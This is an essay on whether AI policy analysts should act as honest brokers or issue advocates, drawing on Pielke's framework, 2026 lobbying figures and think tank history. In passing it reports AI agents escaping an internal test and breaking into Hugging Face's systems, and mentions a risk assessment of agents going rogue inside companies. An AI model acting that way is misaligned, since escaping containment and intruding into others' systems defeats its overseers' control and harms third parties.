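# Honest Brokers and Issue Advocates: The Roles and Credibility of AI Policy Analysts

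## What AI policy analysts do and why their role is disputed

AI policy analysts study how governments might deal with artificial intelligence and report their findings to decision-makers. In Washington these are members of Congress and their staff, the White House and the federal agencies, and in Europe they are ministries, regulators and the European Commission. Analysts have no decision-making power themselves, but they offer the time and technical knowledge that a legislative aide who covers AI alongside several other subjects tends to lack. Their help is useful only if the aide believes them.

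Much of AI policy analysts' work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They disagree most sharply about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or another very large harm that would be hard to reverse. Some think this is unlikely, or that focusing on it distracts from harms people already suffer. Others think it likely enough that they took up policy work because of it.

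Any analyst who writes for officials has to decide how far to lay out the choices and how far to argue for one of them. An honest broker is an expert or body that clarifies or widens the range of policy options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. An issue advocate argues for narrowing the options, often to one preferred policy. The terms come from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., and neither is an insult. An issue advocate can get every fact right, and having strong private opinions doesn't stop someone from being an honest broker.

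### Who the analysts are and what they produce

Many AI policy analysts work at think tanks, organizations outside government that produce research meant to inform policy. One large American think tank is RAND, a non-profit that grew out of research for the US Air Force after the Second World War. Others work at university centres such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Evaluators, a newer kind of employer, test AI models and report what the models can do and how they might go wrong. One evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is at the centre of several recent arguments in Washington. Other analysts work at advocacy groups, which exist to change policy. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, is hard to classify because it does both technical research and public campaigning. In 2023 it organized a one-sentence statement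 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Much of the money for this work comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grantees include Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's own agents (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its main rival is Anthropic, the maker of Claude, whose founders left OpenAI to start it. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) calls them the two biggest frontier AI model companies.

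People move between these places. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to Page Hedley, who runs a group called Guidelight. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at CSET and AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, another funder, and he co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. A career like this is good preparation for advising on AI policy, but it also makes outsiders suspicious.

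AI policy analysts mainly write short memos that answer questions from officials' offices. They also answer such questions in conversation, at briefings that are usually private. Testimony is public, so an analyst has to answer members of both parties under her own name, and the transcript remains. Some analysts also draft bill text, which leaves little room for neutrality, because an analyst who specifies which developers a law covers has made a choice that a memo could have left open.

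Evaluators such as METR add measurements. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It also produced the Frontier Risk Report, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Why donate?* describes the report as a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside these companies go rogue. METR says it also gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with the British government's AI Security Institute.

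An AI policy analyst may do both research and persuasion. Whittlestone writes as an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and her advice in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* covers both. She says analysts should make better arguments for AI safety, promote them more widely, and design policies that cut AI risk while serving an aim officials already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks on infrastructure. They should also keep blueprints for regulation ready for when political interest picks up. She adds that the other aim has to be real and that analysts should not "shoehorn in" safety measures under a false pretext, so an adviser who follows her advice is open with officials about wanting something from them.

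Whittlestone was writing about a period when policymakers showed little interest in AI safety. At the Paris summit of early 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and lawmakers began to ask for meetings. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes one account. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had planned to see one representative in Washington. He estimates that six members came through the room, asking how much time they had and what they should do. The anecdote comes from an interested party, but it is some evidence against the idea that officials only want to hear from neutral sources, because few people in the field are more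 openly committed than Soares. Officials also have plenty to ask about, as POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 bills relating to AI in the current Congress.

### A memo for a Senate committee

Suppose a think tank analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 10%. A Senate committee aide asks her for a memo on licensing frontier developers, which would require companies to get the government's permission before they train or release the most capable models. The aide has no settled view and needs the memo by the end of the week.

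She could write it as an honest broker and compare licensing with alternatives such as compulsory incident reporting, outside audits, liability for damage, or reliance on the voluntary deal that OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta made at the White House on 29 September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, board oversight and external audits. For each option she would give the likely cost, say who would enforce it, and explain what would have to be true about AI for that option to be the best choice. As an issue advocate, she would recommend licensing and spend most of the pages on why and how Congress should adopt it.

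She has reason to favor the second memo because she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Suppose she thinks a good licensing regime would cut that risk by a tenth, from 10% to 9%. Lowering the chance of mass death by a percentage point is more than she could hope to achieve with almost anything else she might write that year. If she believes this, giving licensing the same space and tone as four weaker options looks like a failure to say the most important thing she knows.

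The aide may disagree. Suppose the aide puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% but accepts everything else in the memo, including the claim that licensing removes a tenth of the risk. Licensing would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 of a percentage point, a hundredth of the benefit the analyst expects, and the burden on small developers might well outweigh it. The recommendation therefore depends largely on an estimate they don't share, and no test available this week will settle who is right. If the memo recommends licensing without showing the analyst's 10% estimate, an aide who accepts the recommendation relies on that estimate without knowing it.

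If the aide learns that the analyst has been campaigning for licensing, he may start to doubt even the parts of her memo that have nothing to do with the forecast, such as her account of the alternatives. He may wonder whether she left out an audit scheme that works, or whether her cost estimate for licensing is too low. She may have been scrupulous about all of it, but he can't check, which is why he asked her in the first place. Her colleagues may lose credibility too if the committee decides that the whole think tank has taken a side.

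Keeping quiet has its own problems. She still chooses which options to include and which to put first, and expecting disaster may affect those choices without her noticing. If the aide later learns about the 10% from an interview or a podcast, the neutral memo could look like a trick. And if she is right about the risk and Congress does nothing, keeping her reputation intact will not have been worth the silence. How much trust analysts lose by campaigning is an empirical question, but people on both sides tend to assume the answer that suits them.

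### Why the question is sharp in 2026

Companies are spending more than ever to influence the officials who read these memos. Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and the two leading frontier developers have kept raising their budgets. Anthropic reported spending $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put its second quarter at nearly $2 million, and Infobae put its third at $2.11 million. OpenAI's spending rose from $1 million in the first quarter to $1.53 million in the third. Meta spent far more, at $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

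The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in the companies' accounting methods. It is not obvious how these would add $1.7 million, so the individual filings are the safer figures. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, though the larger firms also lobby on many other issues.

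These figures could lead an analyst to act as either an honest broker or an issue advocate. An aide who hears from so many paid advocates has good reason to value an analyst who isn't promoting a position. But an analyst who fears catastrophe may conclude that if people like her only set out options, the companies will do all the arguing.

However, the companies do not all argue for the same thing. Public First, a political funding group that favours stricter rules and counts Anthropic among its backers, spent more than $63 million on the November midterms, against at least $54 million from its main opponent, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These figures do not support what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".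 If the analyst in the example recommends licensing, she joins a side that an AI company helps to pay for, and the aide may wonder about that even if she has never taken money from the company.

Some people in Washington already assume that AI experts who present themselves as neutral are not. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October. By then, attacks on AI safety groups had begun. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a partisan class of "ostensibly neutral experts" using safety to gain control over the technology. In the Washington Examiner, Crozier (2026) made a related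 charge about groups that warn of AI's harms, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. A long post by the Substack author Kevin Bass, viewed nearly 5 million times, claimed that money from an Anthropic shareholding ends up supporting METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim and noted that Protos had not checked it. METR says that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and its fundraising page also declines donations from their employees, though it does accept free access to the companies' models.

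Politics explains only part of this criticism. The Foundation for Freedom Online is a partisan group, and much of its case against METR consists of who works with whom and what METR's chief executive thinks about immigration, but Bak-Coleman arrives at a similar complaint by asking who the evaluators are and who funds them. He looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, a body of twelve research organizations that wants companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and finds that the same names recur on boards and that, with a few exceptions, the members draw on the same pool of money. That money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time and has put a lot of both into AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think the evaluators are too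 close to the companies. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well placed to judge its models.

Part of the complaint is about conflicts of interest, which are financial or personal ties that could bias an analyst's judgement, whether or not they do. Curi gives the example of a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in who is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, but a reader of the investigation would still want to know about the tie.

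The rest of the complaint is about belief, though critics often treat beliefs and financial ties as the same problem. Someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without having a financial stake or owing anyone a favour. If the analyst writing for the Senate committee has a financial tie, she can disclose it, and the aide can discount what she writes accordingly. Her 10% estimate is harder to allow for, because even if she states it on the first page, he can't know how far it shaped her choice of which options to include.

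## The four roles an expert can take in policy

Roger Pielke Jr. set out his framework in *The Honest Broker* (2007), a book aimed mainly at working scientists. Many of its examples come from climate policy, which he had long studied. Besides the honest broker and the issue advocate, he describes two other roles. A pure scientist does research and has no dealings with the decision-maker. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions without saying which option to prefer.

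Pielke's chapter *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* explains the roles with a visitor from out of town who asks a local where to have dinner. A pure scientist gives him only the government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers questions such as where the nearest vegan restaurant is. An issue advocate steers him to one place. When Pielke retold the story in a talk reported by the Island Institute, the place was McDonald's, and he wondered whether the local owned stock in the company or had a nephew working there. An honest broker tells the visitor about all the restaurants and gives him what he needs to choose between them. Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* compares this to a travel website such as Expedia, which shows people their options without telling them which to choose.

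Pielke calls the roles ideal types. Real advisers only approximate them, fitting some more closely than others, and the same person may play several in a week.

### Two views of science and two of democracy

The four roles come from crossing two questions, what the expert thinks science is for and how she thinks democracy works.

| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
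| **Madison's view of democracy** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider's view of democracy** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

On the linear model, researchers first establish the facts, and agreement on the facts leads to agreement on policy. On the stakeholder model, science that bears on policy is never free of values, and researchers should consider who will use their work and how. The rows are named after James Madison, the fourth US president, and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In Madison's view, policy results from competition among interest groups. An issue advocate joins one of the groups, while a pure scientist publishes and lets any of them use her findings. In Schattschneider's view, the public can't work out every alternative for itself, so leaders and experts offer it choices. The arbiter and the broker both serve whoever has to choose,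 but the arbiter waits for questions, while the broker helps to work out what to ask.

Pielke thinks the linear model is usually wrong about politics. *The Honest Broker* points out that research often increases uncertainty, and reducing uncertainty doesn't necessarily produce agreement. Even if evaluators could measure perfectly how long a task an AI agent can complete, Congress would still have to decide how much paperwork to impose on a ten-person company.

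### Tornadoes and abortion

In *Pielke's Perspective*, a collection of his columns, Pielke (2015) says an expert's choice of role should depend on how far people agree on values and how uncertain the facts are. He says pure scientists and arbiters are most useful when people broadly share values and the uncertainty is manageable. When people disagree about values or contest the facts, which he says is the case for most political issues, the expert should be an advocate if she wants to narrow the range of options or a broker if she wants to widen it.

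He illustrates the test with fifty people in an auditorium. First, someone shouts that a tornado is coming. Everybody wants to live, so they only need to know where the tornado will strike, how soon and how hard. Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, adapts the case so that the people must choose between a basement, which is fairly safe, and a shelter, which is completely safe unless the tornado catches them on the way. With a good forecast, the choice is more or less obvious. Next, the same fifty people must decide whether to permit abortion in their community. They can't settle that with a forecast, and if a scientist offers facts, Pannell expects one side to use them against the other.

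Pielke considers neither kind of politics better than the other, but he thinks experts do damage when they treat the second as if it were the first. He is comfortable with arbitration when the question is narrow enough, and gave vaccine approval as an example in a 2023 University of Colorado podcast.

AI catastrophe fits neither case neatly. Nearly everyone in the auditorium wants to survive, as in the tornado case, but some of them see no sign of a threat, and nobody has a measurement that would settle the question. People who agree about the danger can also disagree about whether licensing is worth the burdens it puts on small developers and the power it gives officials over a technology. Under Pielke's test, the contested facts alone would rule out pure arbitration. The analyst writing for the Senate committee can arbitrate small questions, but for the memo as a whole she has to choose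 between advocacy and brokering.

### The licensing memo in each role

As a pure scientist, she wouldn't write the memo. She might publish a paper on why forecasts of AI catastrophe differ so much. The aide could find it in a journal, but probably not before the end of the week.

As a science arbiter, she waits for the aide's questions. He asks how many companies trained a model above a certain size last year and how many staff a licensing office would need. She gives him both numbers with margins of error. If he never asks whether outside audits would do the job more cheaply, she doesn't bring it up.

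As an issue advocate, she opens with "Congress should require a licence to train or release the most capable AI models." She puts her 10% estimate on the first page and argues that a licence can stop a dangerous model before it is built, whereas liability mostly applies afterwards. She answers the objection about small developers, attaches bill language, and mentions incident reporting only to say why it isn't enough.

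As an honest broker, she covers all five options and matches each to the beliefs that would favour it. Licensing suits an official who thinks one training run could do irreversible damage. Liability suits one who expects the early harms to be small enough for courts to handle. An official who doesn't know what to expect might start with incident reporting, because it produces evidence. She says that informed estimates of the risk range from 0.1% to 10% and that her own is at the top. She may also suggest an option the aide hasn't considered, such as a licensing law that expires after three years unless Congress renews it. Pielke counts inventing options as part of the broker's job, especially when the existing ones have led to gridlock.

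### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke mainly criticizes a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a preferred policy while claiming only to report the facts. The analyst could do this by titling her memo "Technical assessment of five policy options" and scoring each option by the share of catastrophic risk it would remove. Licensing would rank first because it removes a tenth of the risk and the others remove less. The memo would leave out her 10% estimate.

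Every number in this memo could be right. Even the aide, who puts the risk at 0.1%, could accept the ranking, because it depends on the proportion of the risk each option removes, whatever the starting estimate. But the analyst ranked the options on risk reduction alone. She thereby decided, without saying so, that reducing risk matters more than the burden on small developers, which was the question the committee needed to answer.

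Money can produce the same result. Pielke asks how a parent would view a doctor's advice about fever medicines after learning that a company selling ibuprofen had paid the doctor $50,000 the year before. Jurisdynamics' *The Brokers of Science in Environmental Policy* (2007) describes a form of stealth advocacy in which officials make a decision on policy grounds and use scientists as cover. Pielke also accepts that an expert arguing politics through science may sincerely think she is only discussing science.

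That makes stealth advocacy hard to identify from outside. Pielke's best-known example is the reaction to *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued against environmental pessimism. *Scientific American* published a set of attacks on the book under a headline about science defending itself. *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007) reports Pielke's view that the attacks defended one political position against another, and that the headline used the authority of science to support them. One of the book's critics, the environmental scientist John Holdren, had called exposing its errors a scientific duty. Pielke objects to this, but if Holdren believed that the book was full of errors, it is hard to see what else he should have said. Calling him a stealth advocate requires knowing something about his motives or showing that his corrections were selective.

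### Why Pielke prefers committees

Pielke argues that a single person can rarely be a good broker or arbiter on a heated subject, because she has biases and doesn't know everything relevant. A proper licensing memo would need someone who understands model testing, someone who knows administrative law and someone who has run a small software company. Pielke would give the job to an authoritative committee with good links to policymakers.

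Pielke also thinks such bodies should avoid advocacy. In 2005, eleven national science academies sent world leaders a letter calling for specific action on climate change. He replied that academies that behave like interest groups risk losing the trust that leads officials to consult them. They also miss the chance to suggest new options, and it is unclear whom publicly funded academies answer to when they take a political position.

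Broad committees don't solve the problem by themselves, though. Smith (2008), in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, notes that Pielke recommends them as a safeguard but accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, of stealth advocacy, even though it is already a broad committee. A panel on AI could include lawyers, economists and engineers, and its members could still all agree on whether to expect a catastrophe.

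In another review, Kevin Curry and Susan Clark complained that Pielke names bodies that could act as brokers, such as the defunct US Office of Technology Assessment, without showing how they improved decisions. Pielke (2009) called their criticism "well taken" in *Review of The Honest Broker in Policy Sciences*. His framework is therefore weakest on how brokers improve decisions, which is where the think tank analyst needs it, since she has a few days and no committee.

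### Values in the list of options and in the evidence

An analyst who wants to be an honest broker on AI policy has to pick a few options to present, because there could be hundreds of possible laws and nobody publishes a list of them, as airlines do for the flights on a travel website. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, argues that complete neutrality is impossible in practice because advisers always decide which options look feasible or attractive.

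His example is the British government's scientific advisory group on Covid-19. In February and March 2020 its members described restrictions on travel and movement as "draconian", and these options dropped out of early consideration. The members were partly predicting what the public would tolerate, but "draconian" is also a moral word, and they hadn't been asked for a moral opinion. An AI policy analyst does something similar when she leaves a ban on frontier training out of her memo because it is "not realistic".

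Pielke has faced this himself. In 2014 the climate scientist Simon Donner told him on Twitter that one of his newspaper articles about hurricanes was misleading. In *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement*, Donner (2014) writes that Pielke cheerfully admitted leaving most aspects of hurricane preparation out of a 700-word piece. Donner accepts that Pielke had to leave them out. He adds that publishing backup material helps only a little, because someone has to select that material too and few people read it.

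Values also affect what counts as enough evidence. Suppose the analyst has to tell the aide whether current models can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The tests are suggestive, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that they can. She could write that there is no good evidence of this, or she could write a warning. Either might turn out to be a mistake, and the two mistakes have different costs. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a real danger, a warning is worthwhile when the probability is higher than

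F / (F + M).

Given the same tests, whether she should warn depends on how bad she thinks each mistake is. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and she shouldn't warn. If missing the danger is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1% and she should.

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Roussos traces it to a 1953 paper by Richard Rudner, who argued that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how serious a mistake would be. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as choosing a method and classifying unclear results. She holds that scientists have the same duty as anyone else to think about the consequences of their errors.

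She should usually write "20%" and let the aide set the threshold, but that doesn't remove the problem entirely. To reach 20%, she had to decide which tests to trust and whether a half-finished recipe counted as a success. Someone more afraid of missing the danger might have decided differently and arrived at 30%.

None of this allows the expert to believe whatever suits her. Douglas gives values only an indirect role. They help fill the gap that remains after the expert has weighed all the evidence, but they never replace evidence. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom Roussos also cites, distinguishes between judging that data are good enough, given what is at stake for people, and accepting a conclusion because it makes money or helps a political cause. Accepting a conclusion for such reasons is plainly wrong, but philosophers still argue about letting the stakes affect whether data count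 as good enough.

The case for trying to stay neutral anyway is mostly democratic. Voters choose officials partly for their values, but have no say over the analyst's. If her values shape the list of options without the official knowing, she has made part of the decision, and voters can't remove her. W. E. B. Du Bois made a related argument in 1898, that the public will let science guide policy only if it trusts scientists to seek nothing but the truth. Although she can't write a memo free of her values, these are good reasons for her to limit their influence and show where they have entered.

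### The critics and Pielke's replies

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and policy, reviewed the book in American Scientist (2008) under the title *Speaking Honestly to Power*. She says Pielke's framework is too simple, because the line between tornado politics and abortion politics moves as people learn more. Burning a lot of carbon used to look like a lifestyle choice, but climate research has made it look closer to a known hazard. Views of AI could shift in the same way, so an expert who permanently treats it as a dispute over values may be out of date within a year.

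Jasanoff also denies that offering more options always serves the public. In 1984 Britain's Warnock Commission proposed allowing regulated experiments on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation and none after that. By narrowing the options to one negotiated limit, the experts calmed a conflict that more options might have prolonged. Jasanoff recommends that advisers broker scientific alternatives, by which she means being open about what they don't know.

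Smith doubts that honest brokers exist, at least in Washington, and says that policymakers assume everyone has an interest and don't mind. At a conference in 2003 he asked two staff directors of a congressional science committee, a Republican and a Democrat, whom they turned to most for scientific advice. Both said their favourite lobbyist, who knew the subject, explained both sides and would lose his reputation if he gave them false information. These are only two people, but their answers suggest that an open advocate can do a fair amount of honest brokering, because he needs officials to keep talking to him.

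Pielke's main reply is that critics misunderstand what he objects to. He endorsed Curry and Clark's reading that he has nothing against advocacy and asks only that scientists say when they are doing it. He regards all four roles as necessary in a democracy. His later series partly answers the charge that nobody is pure enough to be a broker. He says there that people get too caught up on the word "honest" and that the commitment to clarifying choices is what matters. He also concedes that brokers are sometimes unnecessary because advocacy groups together cover all the options.

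He says less in reply to the objection about values. He quotes Jasanoff approvingly on how unrealistic it is to expect advisers to stick to pure science, but he uses the point against pure scientists and arbiters. It applies equally to a broker who chooses five options out of hundreds. The committee is his best defence, since members with different values will at least leave out different options.

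Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, suggests another role, the thoughtful partisan, an idea he takes from the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom. A thoughtful partisan admits whose interests she serves but uses her knowledge to find steps that opponents can accept. Dotson's model is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute, whose scientists help companies find affordable substitutes for toxic chemicals. In the licensing case, the analyst would say that she wants to reduce catastrophic risk and then look for a form of incident reporting that small developers would support. This approach tends to bring gradual change, as Dotson admits, and that may be too slow for someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible by 2040.

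### Whether the risk of extinction changes the answer

Climate scientists have already had a version of this argument, as Alvarez describes in *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* Michael Mann wrote that staying quiet about such a grave threat would be "an abrogation of our responsibility to society". Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the 2007 IPCC report, declined to say what governments should do because she considered that society's choice. Mann and Solomon are partly addressing different questions, since raising an alarm is different from recommending a policy. Roussos points out that a scientist can tell officials to act on global warming without telling them to adopt a carbon tax. An AI analyst can likewise say that she fears extinction and still write a balanced memo about what to do.

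The best argument for going further and recommending a policy is that even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could save many lives in expectation. Suppose the catastrophe the analyst has in mind is human extinction, and licensing would cut the risk from 10% to 9%. If recommending licensing, instead of only listing it, makes Congress three percentage points more likely to adopt it, her recommendation lowers the chance of extinction by 0.03 of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 2.4 million lives saved. Only a great loss of credibility would outweigh this. The democratic case for leaving the choice to officials also assumes that voters can correct a bad decision later, which would be impossible after extinction.

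Pielke's framework seems to allow for emergencies. He writes that if a child is deathly ill, a parent might ask the doctor to make whatever decisions are necessary without consulting anyone.

But the parent in this example can see that the child is ill and hands over the decision. Congress hasn't handed over its decision, and the aide thinks the analyst's estimate is a hundred times too high. The same arithmetic would also justify deceiving the aide. If three percentage points justify an open recommendation, another three would justify the stealth version of the memo, or telling the aide 20% when the analyst believes 10%. Once enough analysts reason this way, officials can't tell a sincere estimate from a strategic one.

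Pielke uses the Iraq war as a warning. The Bush administration argued for acting on the mere possibility that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and Pielke thinks this pressed intelligence agencies to supply certainty and turned their work into a form of advocacy. Adler reports that Pielke believes the overselling discredited the administration's own agencies and made it harder for the administration to make similar decisions later. Adler finds the parallel with environmental policy "somewhat persuasive". The parallel also applies fairly well to AI, where the case for early action rests on a possibility that nobody can confirm in time.

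If every expert who fears extinction gave up neutrality, the only neutral advice officials got would come from people who see little danger. Experts who raise alarms are already unusual. Roussos observes that two scientists can agree on every fact and still differ in how much uncertainty bothers them, and that the more worried one is more likely to volunteer for policy work.

The arguments against advocacy are strongest against concealment, and weaker against an analyst who puts her estimate and her recommendation on the first page. If she believes extinction is at stake, she would find it hard to justify keeping quiet about the risk, and no version of the honest broker role requires her to. Her belief may also justify openly recommending an option she thinks is far better than the others, though whether campaigning for it would work is a separate, strategic question. It doesn't justify leaving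 out the alternatives. If a licensing law pushed the most dangerous work into countries without one, a committee that had heard only about licensing would have no other option ready, and higher stakes make that mistake worse.

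## How think tanks moved from research towards advocacy

An analyst rarely chooses her role alone, because her employer decides what she works on, how long she has and who reads the result. For much of the twentieth century, American think tanks expected slow, scholarly research from their staff, but since the 1970s many have also expected them to win arguments. Political scientists studying this change find that advocacy gave some think tanks a great deal of power but may have reduced officials' trust in experts in general.

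### Weaver's three types

Kent Weaver, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described a crowded market in *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989). Think tank managers could follow one of three models, each with a built-in tension. James McGann, who later wrote about the models with Weaver, describes the funding and products of each model in *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016).

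| Type | Main funding | Typical product | Characteristic tension | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **University without students** | Foundations, companies and individuals | Books and journal articles | Scholarly care against the short, clear answers officials want | Brookings Institution |
| **Contract researcher** | Government agencies | Reports for the agency that ordered them | Objectivity against the client's preferences | RAND, Urban Institute |
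| **Advocacy tank** | Foundations, companies and individuals, often linked to a particular interest | Short papers on current debates | Consistent values against a reputation for objectivity | Heritage Foundation, Center for American Progress |

Contract researchers find it easier than academics to be relevant, because the client tells them what it wants to know. But the client may also have a preferred answer. In 1995 USAID, the American foreign aid agency, sponsored a study of its programmes in post-apartheid South Africa. One of its conclusions was that the programmes deferred too often to the ruling African National Congress. McGann says USAID refused to release the study until the researchers cut that conclusion.

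Advocacy think tanks hire more from government, parties and interest groups than from universities, and their leaders set the agenda. Busy officials find these think tanks' short papers useful, but readers who suspect that the values came before the analysis may ignore them. McGann points out that being independent of any one donor doesn't make a think tank objective or nonpartisan, and he counts Heritage among the think tanks with this kind of independence.

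Weaver warned that mixing the models can be difficult too, and the tensions in the table suggest why. Suppose the analyst with the licensing memo worked for a think tank that did studies for the Commerce Department and also campaigned for licensing. Department officials might doubt any study that favoured licensing, and the campaigners might resent one that didn't. The staff would also be hard to manage, because Weaver noted that think tank employees may resist direction of any kind, which is a smaller problem in a university than in a campaign. Many organizations mix the models anyway, and McGann says most think tanks don't fit neatly into one category.

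### Rich on why influence lagged behind numbers

In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), the political scientist Andrew Rich counted fewer than 70 think tanks in 1970 and more than 300 by the turn of the century. He argues that their influence did not grow in proportion.

According to Rich, the older think tanks kept a low profile until the 1960s and seldom argued in public. Brookings scholars used to joke that they wrote books for policymakers but that college students read them. Many of the newer think tanks had a known ideology and worked hard to get noticed. Rich thinks their behaviour led officials to see experts in general as less credible, including those who had stayed out of advocacy.

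Rich interviewed 135 people at think tanks and at the policymaking and funding organizations that use or support their work. He also reports a survey of congressional staff and journalists, and case studies of health care and telecommunications reform in the 1990s and the 2001 tax cut.

Rich opens his book with the welfare debate of 2002, when Congress was due to renew the 1996 welfare law. Four think tanks, including Heritage and Brookings, published studies of how welfare affects marriage and promoted them with briefings and press events. From January to April, the *Washington Post* mentioned these think tanks 12 times in connection with welfare reform. It mentioned a total of twice Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin, which all had well-known welfare scholars. Rich calls this a crude measure, but it shows who was getting noticed. The experts agreed on very little,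 and their proposals ranged from housing vouchers to the promotion of sexual abstinence.

The lag in influence could reflect more competition for officials' attention rather than a loss of credibility. Congress did not pass four times as many laws or hire four times as many aides, so each think tank would have had a smaller share of that attention even if nobody trusted it less. The interviews and the survey are therefore more important to Rich's case than the count, because in them he asked people directly how credible they found think tanks.

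Officials still wanted research. In the chapter *Political Credibility*, Rich quotes a saying that "you can't really play in the policy game unless you have a study." An official who thinks this way needs a study to cite and may not care much whether it is right.

### Fagan on partisan think tanks

E. J. Fagan of the University of Illinois Chicago thinks advocacy worked much better than Rich's account might suggest. His book *The Thinkers* covers four think tanks close to the parties: Heritage and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) on the right, and the Center for American Progress and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities on the left. He explained his findings in an interview with Grossmann (2024), *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*.

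Drawing on Heritage's own anniversary history, Fagan traces the foundation's origins to two congressional staffers, Paul Weyrich and Ed Feulner. They were angry that AEI had published a book against subsidies for supersonic passenger jets about a week after Congress voted on them. AEI's president told them he hadn't been trying to influence the vote. Heritage, founded in 1973, set out to produce research quickly, release it when it could do the most good, and use it to lobby Congress. Fagan says most think tanks founded since then have copied this model. He once worked at one where three people did research, two lobbied on it and two publicized it.

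In most democracies, Fagan says, parties control their own think tanks, often with some public money. American parties need the same help with policy and staffing, but they get it from private organizations that depend on a few rich, ideological donors. These organizations act as "surrogate staff" for policymakers and can pull a party away from the centre. He thinks the polarization of American political elites, which began in the late 1970s, would not have started without them. That is hard to test because conservative Southern voters were moving from the Democrats to the Republicans in the same period, which also drove the parties apart.

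His main example is the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. In the late 1980s Heritage proposed requiring everyone to buy insurance, subsidizing those who couldn't afford it, and making insurers accept all applicants. Democrats later built the act on that framework, though Heritage opposed the result. In early 2010 the Democrats lost the Senate seat that gave them their 60-vote majority, and the White House chief of staff argued for a much smaller bill. Analysts at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities then wrote a memo on how to finish the reform through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority.

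Each think tank wanted a particular result, but each also gave officials an option they might not have thought of. Pielke counts adding options as part of the honest broker's job. An advocacy think tank can therefore widen officials' choices as well as narrow them, though it probably won't suggest options it dislikes.

Fagan also says that Heritage almost immediately became more influential than any other think tank in Washington. This is compatible with Rich's finding if advocacy benefits the organization that does it, while the harm is spread across experts in general. A partisan think tank also doesn't need the other party's trust, as long as its own party is sometimes in power.

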